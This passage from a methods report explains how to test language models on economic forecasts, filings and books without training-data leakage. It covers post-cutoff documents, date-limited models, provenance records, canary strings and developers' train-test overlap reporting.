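new score = large model's score + α × (keep model's score − forget model's score).

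The number α sets the strength of the adjustment. If the forget model favors a token much more than the keep model does, the large model becomes less likely to choose it. On Google's Gemma 3, the adjustment greatly reduced recall of company mergers and barely lowered the score on a general-knowledge test.

The method needs access to the large model's token scores, which rules out most commercial models. A tester must also know which material the model should forget, which is difficult when it could have learned an outcome from many different texts. The method doesn't change the large model's parameters, so anything the tester leaves out may still influence its answers.

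## Testing only on documents published after training

Testing on documents written after a model's training ended is the strongest protection against leakage, because the model can't have memorized them. Testers don't have to find out what the model remembers or stop it from using that memory.

An extraction test needs a document newer than the model's training text, while a forecasting test only needs the outcome to be newer. For example, if a model's training text ended in 2025, a tester could give it a company's 2024 report and ask it to forecast 2026 revenue. If the model can search the web, the tester also has to collect the forecast before the outcome becomes public.

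### New statistics, filings and books

Statistical agencies follow a published calendar. In the United States, they usually release each month's jobs figures on the first Friday of the next month, consumer prices around the middle of that next month, and the first estimate of GDP about a month after the quarter ends. Testers can write the questions in advance, collect the models' answers and score them on release day. Each release repeats or revises earlier figures, so only the figure for the latest period is completely new.

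Company filings arrive less often. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S* explains that US companies file three quarterly reports a year on Form 10-Q, within 40 days for larger companies and 45 days for the rest. The annual 10-K covers the fourth quarter. The SEC (2026), the US securities regulator, has proposed letting companies replace the quarterly reports with one half-yearly report. A company that switched would give testers two new filings a year instead of four. Testers also need to check when the figures first became public, since an earlier press release may have included them, and avoid questions about material repeated from older filings.

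Books whose copyright has expired are old, and entering the public domain doesn't make them new to the web. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, had memorized most of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* while the book was still in copyright. The only public-domain works that can be new to the web are those newly digitized or newly dedicated to the public domain.

A newly scanned book is useful as a held-out test only if its text was not already online. A library may digitize a novel that Project Gutenberg has offered for years, and a book with no online text may still have online reviews and summaries. The best candidates are obscure books and previously unpublished manuscripts, but even these may soon end up in training data. Harvard's team released the Institutional Books collection in 2025, and in 2026 *A Language Model from 1913* described a model trained mostly on it.

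Authors can also dedicate a new novel to the public domain. If they haven't posted the text before, it is as suitable for testing as any other new novel, and anyone can republish it with the test. But testers can't count on a regular supply of such books the way they can with statistics and filings, so they may have to pay for new writing.

### Live forecasts of US statistics

*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* reports the first results from LiveMacroEval, which covers 16 US indicators of production, spending, inflation, employment and housing. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models searched the web and made a new estimate of each indicator every hour. They started in the last week of the month being estimated and stopped at the official release. The main results cover releases from 1 December 2025 to 5 May 2026.

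For three indicators, the researchers let GPT-5 continue for five days after the release. The table shows how its estimates changed.

| Indicator | Release date | Typical estimate before release | Official figure | Error before release | Error within a day after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, March 2026 | 10 April | About 2.6% | 3.3% | About 0.7 points | Close to zero |
| Unemployment, March 2026 | 3 April | 4.40–4.45% | 4.3% | 0.10–0.15 points | Close to zero |
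| GDP growth, first quarter of 2026 | 30 April | 2.1–2.3% | 2.0% | 0.1–0.3 points | Close to zero |

If the researchers had run the test a day late, GPT-5 could have found the number on the web despite its training cutoff, and the test would have measured its ability to look up the answer.

The researchers also take the quick correction as evidence that poor searching didn't cause most of the earlier errors. That evidence is weak, because a published headline figure is much easier to find than scattered clues about a figure that is still unknown.

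To combine indicators with different units, the researchers used the forecasts to predict how share prices would react to each release. They took the difference between a model's forecast and the Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast of professional economists. They then multiplied it by the usual effect of such a surprise on S&P 500 futures, and compared the result with the actual price change around the release. The score is

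(C − M) ÷ (C + M),

where M is the sum of squared errors using the model's forecasts and C is the sum using the consensus. A score of 0 matches the consensus, and a positive score beats it.

GPT-5 scored +0.004, which is effectively a tie, and the other three models scored below zero. The models did better on production and housing than on spending and inflation. Since share prices also move for other reasons, even a perfect forecast of every indicator would not score 1.

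The models probably did not simply copy published forecasts, though a model with web access could do well that way. Their last estimates typically differed from the consensus by 0.42 standard deviations of past surprises, and the gap did not shrink as the release approached. They may still have used other people's forecasts as one source among many.

### Simulated and real-time inflation forecasts

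*ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated past forecasts with real-time ones from the same model, GPT-4 Turbo. Every hour from 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025, the researchers, from the San Francisco Fed and two universities, asked the model to forecast US inflation for the current month and each of the next 12 months. The model had no internet access.

In October 2025, they sent nearly the same prompt with dates from January 2019 to April 2024, telling the model to assume it was the given date and to use no later information. The table compares the current-month forecasts with those of the Cleveland Fed, which publishes daily estimates of inflation. Errors are mean squared, so lower is better.

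| Forecasts | Period | GPT-4 Turbo | Cleveland Fed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, before the cutoff | January 2019 – April 2023 | 0.217 | 0.098 | 2.2 |
| Simulated, after the cutoff | May 2023 – April 2024 | 0.230 | 0.018 | 12.8 |
| Real-time | May 2024 – June 2025 | 0.080 | 0.011 | 7.3 |

GPT-4 Turbo's error was lowest in real time, but inflation was also steadier then and easier to predict. Dividing the model's error by the Cleveland Fed's adjusts for this, and by that measure the model looked fairly competitive before its cutoff and much worse afterwards. It got the direction of change wrong in 24% of months before the cutoff and 54% in real time, compared with 18% and 15% for the Cleveland Fed.

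The middle row shows that performance fell at the cutoff, not when the researchers switched to real-time questions. A simulated forecast can therefore be a useful test if the simulated date is after the model's training ended.

The study also found a likely leak. When the prompt gave a date in May 2021 and asked for inflation a year later, 17.5% of the forecasts were 8.6%. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, but the actual figure for May 2022 was 8.53%.

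However, lookahead bias may not explain the whole decline. By June 2025, GPT-4 Turbo had information that was about two years old, while the Cleveland Fed had current oil and gasoline prices. In the simulated forecasts for 2021, the model could use news from 2021 as well as later outcomes. Losing the recent news would have made its forecasts worse even if it had never used the outcomes.

Alam and colleagues added search results to the prompt and say this made the forecasts more varied but not necessarily more accurate. In LiveMacroEval, GPT-5, a newer model with its own search tool, did much better and tied with professional economists. The poor real-time results therefore apply to GPT-4 Turbo as the researchers used it, not to language models in general.

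### Uncertain cutoffs, updates and leaked queries

Testing on documents published after training depends on knowing when training ended. OpenAI said in November 2023 that GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge ran to April 2023, but its documentation later gave the cutoff as 1 December 2023. Seven of the 12 months in the middle row of the table fall between those dates.

A stated cutoff can also be later than the actual cutoff for a particular source. OLMo-2's indexed Federal Reserve text, for example, ended about a year before the model's stated cutoff. This does little harm, because the tester only loses some usable documents. A stated cutoff that is too early is more dangerous, because the test may then include documents the model was trained on. Documents published after the release of the exact model version under test are a safer choice.

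Even then, a provider may update the model during a long test. Alam and colleagues note that updates may be automatic and reach users at different times, so the same model name may not always refer to the same model. Testers can avoid this by downloading an open-weight model and keeping the files.

The test itself can also leak. In *REPLIQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) treated one unpublished part of their test as potentially leaked as soon as they had sent it to commercial models.

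Keeping a test's questions private offers only partial protection when the documents are public. The team behind Financial Touchstone, a test on annual reports, kept its questions and answers off the web until publication. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* says this gives "reasonable confidence" that models had not trained directly on the test items. But companies publish their annual reports, so a model could still have learned the answers from those.

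### Planning for a test to expire

A document published after today's models were trained will still predate the training of later models. RepLiQA accounts for this by dividing its test into five parts, published at different times.

The team hired writers to create 17,954 documents, each about 1,000 words long, on imaginary people, places and events. Other workers wrote five questions for each document. For about a fifth of the questions, the correct response is that the document doesn't contain the answer. The documents resemble news stories and company policies, but their facts don't appear anywhere else.

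| Part | Questions | Release date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17,955 | 12 June 2024 |
| 1 | 17,955 | 9 December 2024 |
| 2 | 17,955 | 10 February 2025 |
| 3 | 17,955 | 14 April 2025 |
| 4 | 17,950 | 9 June 2025 |

Monteiro and colleagues tested 16 models on both TriviaQA, which uses Wikipedia articles, and part 0 of RepLiQA. All 16 did better on TriviaQA. The researchers suggest that the models relied on memory for TriviaQA, but the two tests also differ in their documents and questions, so memory may not explain the whole gap.

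Staggered releases can also help detect leakage. The team assigned almost all the documents to the five parts at random within each topic, so the parts should be about equally difficult. If a model whose training ended in January 2025 does much better on parts 0 and 1 than on the later parts, it probably trained on those two.

This comparison does not work for models trained after June 2025, because all five parts were public by then. The licence also allows developers to train on the data, though the team asks them not to. To repeat the comparison with current models, a test builder would need to keep some parts unpublished. With official statistics, agencies release new data every month for free, and each release can serve as a new part.

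### How many new documents a test needs

Waiting for new documents limits the size of a test. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of that share is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

Suppose a tester asks a model each month for a year whether inflation will rise or fall. If the model gets half of the 12 answers right, the standard error is √(0.25 ÷ 12), or about 14 percentage points. A rough 95% confidence interval extends two standard errors either way, from about 22% to 78%, so the tester can't distinguish a model that guesses from a good forecaster. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take 100 months, or more than eight years.

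With 1,000 independent questions about new filings, the standard error at 50% accuracy would be only 1.6 percentage points. A tester could get close to this by asking one question about each of 1,000 companies. Asking 100 questions about each of ten companies would be much easier, but those questions would not be independent, because a model that misreads the units in one table may get every question about that table wrong.

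The usual correction estimates how many independent questions a clustered test is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

Here m is the number of questions per filing, and ρ measures how similar the results are within a filing. ρ is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the model gets either all or none of each filing's questions right.

Nandula's test has 1,000 questions from 90 filings, or about 11 per filing. If the correlation ρ between results from the same filing were 0.2, the test would be as precise as one with about 330 independent questions, and the standard error at 50% accuracy would be 2.7 points instead of 1.6. If ρ were 1, the equivalent would be only 90 questions, with a standard error of 5.3 points. Nandula doesn't report ρ, but similar results within a filing are plausible. Scale and unit errors, which could recur across questions about the same filing, made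 up 57% of the wrong answers that passed the study's automatic checks in its basic setup. The published confidence intervals are calculated as if the questions were independent, so they are probably too narrow.

The two filings from each company may also share a layout and accounting terms. A tester could allow for this by grouping the questions by company instead, which would leave only 45 groups.

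Repeated forecasts of one figure add even less. LiveMacroEval collected hundreds of thousands of hourly estimates, but one of its checks covered 196 combinations of model, indicator and month, about 49 per model. In another part of the study, GPT-5's forecasts for one GDP release led to 1,423 simulated bets, and a single official figure settled all of them. The researchers acknowledge that they have few releases, and they plan to keep the test running.

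### Training models that stop at a fixed date

Researchers can also keep the old documents and train a new model only on text from before a fixed date. Such a model can read later documents without having memorized them, as ChronoGPT did in the tests on Federal Reserve documents.

Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, trained 12 models with 1.3 billion parameters each from scratch, each on about 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of web pages. The training text ends in a different year for each model, from 2013 to 2024.

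They selected pages by the date on which Common Crawl collected them. A page collected in 2015 may be much older, but it can't contain anything written after 2015. Selecting by the date printed on a page would be riskier, because the page's owner may have edited it after that date.

The team used a modern model to write the example questions and answers for post-training, which could still have introduced newer facts. They therefore allowed each example to contain only words from a document of the right period or from a short list of common function words. A program rejected any example that broke this rule, leaving about 60,000 examples per year.

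The researchers checked the cutoffs by measuring how well each model predicted company news from different quarters. Predictions got steadily worse after each model's final year, as expected if the model had not seen later text.

### DatedGPT's lookahead premium

Yan and colleagues then used the models to measure lookahead bias in share-price forecasts. The models rated 61,290 company headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, neutral or bad for the share price. For the clean forecasts, each model rated only headlines from the year after its training text ended, so the 2018 model rated headlines from 2019. For the biased forecasts, the 2024 model rated the headlines from every year.

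Ratings from the clean models predicted the next day's returns. When ratings were one standard deviation higher, returns were 28.3 basis points (0.283 percentage points) higher. For the 2024 model, the difference was 33.0 basis points.

The researchers also estimated a "lookahead premium" with this regression:

next-day return = β₁ × clean rating + β₂ × (biased rating − clean rating) + adjustments for the company and date.

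If the 2024 model's ratings add useful information, β₂ is positive. The estimated premium was 26.4 basis points per standard deviation of the difference between the ratings, with a t-statistic of 10.65. The overall predictive strength of the ratings rose by only 4.7 points, from 28.3 to 33.0, so the 26.4 points are not the amount by which lookahead bias raised returns.

The premium may also include effects other than memory. Suppose two models rate headlines with random errors and neither knows the outcome. The two sets of ratings together will usually predict returns better than one set alone, because some of the errors cancel out. The regression would then give a positive β₂ without any lookahead bias. The researchers could check this by replacing the 2024 model with a second clean model, such as one whose training text ended a year earlier.

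The rise from 28.3 to 33.0 is easier to interpret, though the 2024 model might just be better at reading. Yan and colleagues think this is unlikely because they trained every version on about the same amount of text.

### What small models can show about large ones

DatedGPT shows that headlines can help predict returns even when the outcome can't have been in the model's training data. A larger model might predict returns better from the same headlines. But the experiment can't show how much of a commercial model's forecasting score comes from memory.

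Suppose a small dated model gets 55% of forecasts right and a large commercial model gets 70%. The 15-point gap could come from better reasoning, memory, or both. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) therefore recommends comparing a dated model with an ordinary model of similar size, and describes the result as a "conservative lower bound" on lookahead bias. For a large model, that bound holds only if memory affects its forecasts at least as much as it affects those of the smaller ordinary model. This is plausible, since larger models usually remember more, but a model that reasons better may gain less from remembering.

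Larger dated models would make the comparison more useful. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained one with 4 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of web text in date order and saved a version for each year from 2013 to 2024. The 2024 version averaged 58.1% on seven reasoning tests, compared with 48.9% for ChronoGPT and 69.2% for Google's Gemma 3 4B. Kelly and colleagues conclude that researchers lose very little performance by using dated training text. However, the 11-point gap with Gemma is substantial, and Gemma is far weaker than the leading commercial models.

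Public-domain books can also serve as new documents if a model's training text ends early enough. The model in *A Language Model from 1913* was trained on text up to 1913, and US copyright has expired on books published through 1930. Novels from 1914 to 1930 are therefore free to republish and newer than the model's training text. But the model scored 36.1% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning on which guessing scores 25%. Its results on a novel would reveal little about how well a modern model reads.

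Old text can also contain newer information. The 1913 team had to remove library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses from its scans. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on text from before 1931. They tried to filter out later material, but the model still learned some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. They warn that such leaks can come from misdated documents or from modern introductions and footnotes in old books.

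## What to record about each source

Testers need a provenance record of where each document came from, when it became public and what they did to it. If they can't show when a filing became public, nobody else can check whether it was new to the model.

The record should let a later researcher find the exact text, repeat any changes made to it and see the terms for sharing it. It should also list each model tested, with its exact version, the test date, whether the model could search the web, and the cutoff its developer stated at the time. Developers sometimes change a stated cutoff, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 Turbo.

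The details depend on the kind of source:

| To establish | Book | Statistic | Filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which document | Author, title, edition and catalogue number | Agency, series and units | Company identifier, accession number and form type |
| What period it belongs to | Date of original publication | Reference period, such as January 2008 | End of the financial period |
| When it became public | Earliest known digital release | Date and time of release | Acceptance time and official filing date |
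| Which version | Date of the file's last update | Vintage | Amendments and corrections |

### Books

Project Gutenberg gives every ebook a catalogue number and a release date, which is the day it first published the ebook. The printed book's publication date is harder to find. Project Gutenberg's *Offline Catalogs and Feeds* explains that the downloadable catalogue leaves it out because the ebooks differ substantially from their printed sources and sometimes combine several editions. An ebook's web page may give details of the original publication, but only if the ebook was released after about 2022. For earlier releases, a tester may have to check a scanned title page or compare the text with a printed copy.

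A book's Project Gutenberg release date shows only that the text was online by then, since another site may have posted it earlier. *The Great Gatsby* entered the US public domain in January 2021, so Project Gutenberg could not freely publish it before that. But the novel was already in Books3, a collection of pirated books released in 2020. A tester should search other online libraries too and record the earliest date found.

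A Project Gutenberg catalogue number doesn't identify an exact text, because the site often corrects typos and other errors in its books. It keeps many earlier versions, and since mid-2024 it has kept them mostly on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Project Gutenberg determines copyright status only for the United States, so a tester elsewhere has to check local law.

Since September 2024, most of the site's books have also had an automatically generated summary, based on roughly the first 12,000 words. An obscure novel may therefore have a partial plot summary online even if no reader has written one. Testers who choose obscure books should record whether such a summary exists.

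### Statistics

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis runs both FRED, a database of current economic figures, and ALFRED, its archive of earlier vintages. The FRED Blog's *ALFRED at 15* (2021) shows why a record needs the vintage. On 1 February 2008, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that the United States had lost 17,000 jobs in January. On 7 March it revised its estimate to a loss of 22,000, and by March 2021 the figure was a gain of 11,000. If an answer key gives only the series and the month, either a loss or a gain could therefore be correct.

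ALFRED stores each value with a real-time period, the dates between which it was the current figure. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Real-Time Periods*, a request that specifies no dates returns the data as they stand today. A tester who wants the first release has to ask for it, for example by choosing the "Observations, Initial Release Only" option listed in the St. Louis Fed's *Download Data Help*.

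That option can give the wrong answer for monthly changes. The payroll series lists total jobs, and each release usually also revises the previous months. Suppose an agency first puts December employment at 138,000,000. A month later it revises December to 138,050,000 and puts January at 138,033,000, so it reports a loss of 17,000 jobs. Subtracting the first December figure from the first January figure would instead give a gain of 33,000. To get the change the agency reported, a tester needs to take both months from the same vintage.

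ALFRED also lacks some facts that belong in the record. Its real-time periods give dates but no time of day, which matters if a model can search the web on the morning of a release. Its list of vintage dates leaves out releases that changed nothing, according to SAS's documentation for its statistical software, so it is not a full release calendar. For most series, vintages begin only when the series joined FRED. In all these cases, the agency's dated news release is the better source.

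### Filings

A record of an EDGAR filing needs both the company's Central Index Key (CIK) and the filing's accession number. The CIK is a permanent number that EDGAR gives each company, and the accession number is unique to each accepted submission. An accession number consists of the submitter's CIK, two digits for the year and a running count. The submitter may be a company that handles filings for others, so the CIK in the accession number may not be that of the company the filing is for. In an example from the SEC's *Accessing EDGAR Data*, filing 0001193125-15-118890 is in the folder of a company with the CIK 1122304.

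According to the SEC's *Webmaster Frequently Asked Questions*, each filing's header gives the end of the reporting period, the official filing date, the date of the last correction, and the date and time EDGAR accepted the submission. None of these shows when the filing first appeared on the SEC's website. Filings often appear within one to three minutes of acceptance, but the SEC does not guarantee this.

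The gap can be longer in the evening, because some filings submitted after 5:30 p.m. Eastern time do not come out until the next business day. Certent's *Timing of Filing*, a help page for filing software, describes a quarterly report that EDGAR accepted at 6:04 p.m. on 8 May 2018, with an official filing date of 9 May. Recording both the acceptance time and the official filing date avoids confusion.

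A company can also amend a report. Southwest Airlines lists a 223-page 10-K dated 5 February 2026 and a 12-page amendment (Form 10-K/A) dated the next day. A tester who uses only the original might base a question on something the company has since corrected. SEC staff sometimes let a company correct or remove a filing that EDGAR has already accepted, for instance because it contained sensitive information. A link to EDGAR therefore doesn't guarantee that later researchers will find the same document, or any document.

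### Hashes and archived copies

A content hash lets researchers check that they have the same file. It is a short string of characters computed from a file of any length. The same file always produces the same string, and changing even one comma produces a different one. With a modern cryptographic hash, nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash.

The hash covers the file's exact bytes, so two copies of a novel with identical words but different line breaks have different hashes. The tester should ideally hash both the original download and the text the model received. Nobody can rebuild a document from its hash, so the tester also has to keep a copy. Saving the page in an independent web archive also produces a dated capture, which is evidence that the document was public by that day.

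KL3M, the collection of legal and government documents, offers a schema that testers can adapt. Bommarito and colleagues store nine fields for every original document:

- `content`, the original file in compressed form
- `format`, such as PDF or HTML
- `source`, the address or other identifier of the original
- `license`, the document's legal status
- `blake2b`, a hash named after the function that produces it
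- `id`, a unique identifier for the document
- `dataset_id`, the collection it belongs to
- `size`, in bytes
- `extra`, any other details from the source

For a 168-page government handbook for loggers from 1951, for example, the additional details include library catalogue numbers and subject headings.

KL3M stores the extracted text separately, with a link to the original file. If two programs extract the text differently, it can keep both results. A document's format can affect a model's score. Ben Yoash and colleagues supply the text for each SECQUE question in four versions, with tables in HTML or Markdown (a simpler text format) and with or without a header naming the company and filing date. Models did best overall with HTML tables and headers. The header could also help a model recall the filing, so the record should state which version the tester used.

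KL3M has nine fields for each document, but none is for the date the document became public or the models tested on it. A tester can put the date in `extra`, but should store the list of tested models separately, because it will grow while the document stays the same.

### A sample record

This record is for NVIDIA's 10-K for fiscal 2026. It uses KL3M's fields and adds the details that a test requires.

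| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| `id` | 0001045810-26-000021 (the accession number) |
| `dataset_id` | edgar |
| `source` | EDGAR, CIK 0001045810, file nvda-20260125.htm |
| `format` | text/html |
| `license` | Written by the company; the SEC describes public EDGAR filings as free to access and reuse |
| `content` | The downloaded file, compressed |
| `size` | Number of bytes in the downloaded file |
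| `blake2b` | Hash of the downloaded file |
| `extra`: company | NVIDIA Corp |
| `extra`: form type | 10-K |
| `extra`: period | Fiscal year ended 25 January 2026 |
| `extra`: accepted | 25 February 2026, 16:42:19 US Eastern time |
| `extra`: official filing date | 25 February 2026 |
| `extra`: amendments | Any 10-K/A or correction, and the date the tester last checked |
| `extra`: same facts elsewhere | Company press release, 25 February 2026 |
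| Changes | None, or a description of each change and the hash of the resulting text |
| Tests | Model version, test date, stated cutoff and web access, with a new line for each test |

The size and hash have to come from the tester's own download. The identifiers and times are in *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026), a data provider's summary of the filing. The same provider's *EDGAR Index APIs* defines its "filed at" time as the moment EDGAR accepted the submission. A tester should still copy the identifiers and times from the header on EDGAR, since a provider can make mistakes or use a term differently.

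The record should include the press release because NVIDIA also published its main results there. One date for the whole 10-K isn't enough, because the report repeats older figures. The training data for Claude Haiku 4.5 ended in July 2025, so the fiscal 2026 revenue was new to that model, but the fiscal 2025 revenue in the same table was not. Each question needs the date its answer first became public. SECQUE already stores an accession number, page and section for each question, so a test builder could add this date in another column.

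The filing came out 64 days before GPT-6 Astra's stated cutoff, so OpenAI could have trained the model on it, but we can't tell from the record whether it did. Dates are more useful for ruling out training, which they can do if a document and its facts first became public after the developer had finished training the exact version being tested.

### Documenting the test and marking its files

Besides recording the provenance of each source, testers need to describe the finished test. In 2024 MLCommons, an AI engineering consortium, released Croissant, a standard format for this. A Croissant description is a small, machine-readable file that gives the dataset's name, creators, licence and publication date, lists its files with their hashes, and describes what each column contains.

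The publication date in a Croissant file is the date of the dataset, so a test published in 2026 could contain filings from 2018. Testers should therefore put the accession number, acceptance time and other source details in columns of the dataset itself, where Croissant can describe them. Langlais and colleagues do something similar in Common Corpus, a training collection, by storing a licence and language with every document and a source address for the vast majority. Their cultural documents also have a year of creation, which developers can use to train a model only on old text, but testers can't use it to work out when a book went online.

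Developers can leave a test out of training only if they recognize it. Some test builders therefore add a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else. A code of 32 random hexadecimal digits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so no one will produce it by accident. Before training, a developer can search the corpus for the code and remove any file that contains it. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, it was probably trained on a file that contained it.

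*Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, by Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), describes several weaknesses of this method. Many tests have no canary string, and anyone who copies the questions can leave the string out. A web page may also quote the string without the questions, so a model could learn the string without seeing the questions.

For tests built on public documents, the main problem with a canary string is that it appears only in the tester's file. If a tester adds one to a set of questions about NVIDIA's 10-K, a developer can remove the questions but will still collect the 10-K from EDGAR. Copies elsewhere also lack the string. For example, Hugging Face already hosts a dataset that contains the text of this 10-K, cut into short passages, along with documents from 29 other companies. A canary string protects an invented or altered document better, because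 the tester's files are the original source of that text.

### What developers report

Testers can document the test, but only developers can search a private training corpus. Zhang and colleagues argue that a developer who publishes a model's score on a public test should also publish either the training data or figures for train-test overlap, which is how much of the test was in that data. They compare this to statisticians reporting a confidence interval with a result.

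One study examined the main models of 30 developers, using results released before September 2024. Nine had enough published information for outsiders to judge the overlap between training and test data. Four of these had open training data, and the other five came with a published analysis of the overlap. The remaining 21 had scores on public tests but no adequate information about overlap.

Even the published analyses were incomplete. OpenAI reported overlap figures for six of the eight public tests for which it gave GPT-4's scores, and Alibaba reported them for eight of Qwen2's 14. Alibaba and another developer, Writer, published their figures only after the researchers asked, and Apple added details. Writer found some overlap with 13 of the 27 tests it checked, including NarrativeQA, whose questions are about books and film scripts.

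Zhang and colleagues also propose a way to measure a test's overlap with training data without revealing that data. Outside researchers publish the test and the software. The developer runs the software on its private corpus and returns an overlap score for each question, and the researchers combine these scores into one for the whole test. Several developers showed interest, but few adopted the method, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of incentives.

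The measured overlap between a text and the training data depends on how the software counts. In one example, a 12-word sentence contains ten runs of three words, three of which also appear in the training data. Those three runs cover seven different words. A yes-or-no measure counts the sentence as overlapping, a measure based on runs gives 3/10, and a measure based on words gives 7/12. Developers most often used runs of 13 tokens.

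This method needs some changes for tests built on filings or statistics. It measures overlap separately for a question's input and its answer, but in these tests the input often includes a passage from the source. If the corpus contains the filing, the input will show high overlap even if the question never leaked. An answer such as "$130,497 million" will show no overlap even if it leaked, because it is shorter than the 13 tokens needed for a match. A useful report would give separate figures for the source passage and the question, and would search for the answer together with the company and year.

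Developers disclose more in 2026, but mostly not enough to settle such cases. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but not a list of documents or overlap figures for particular tests. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra gives the approximate amount of text and the main kinds of source. Only OpenAI can search that model's training data for a passage from a 10-K, whereas anyone can search Olmo 3's because its developers publish it.
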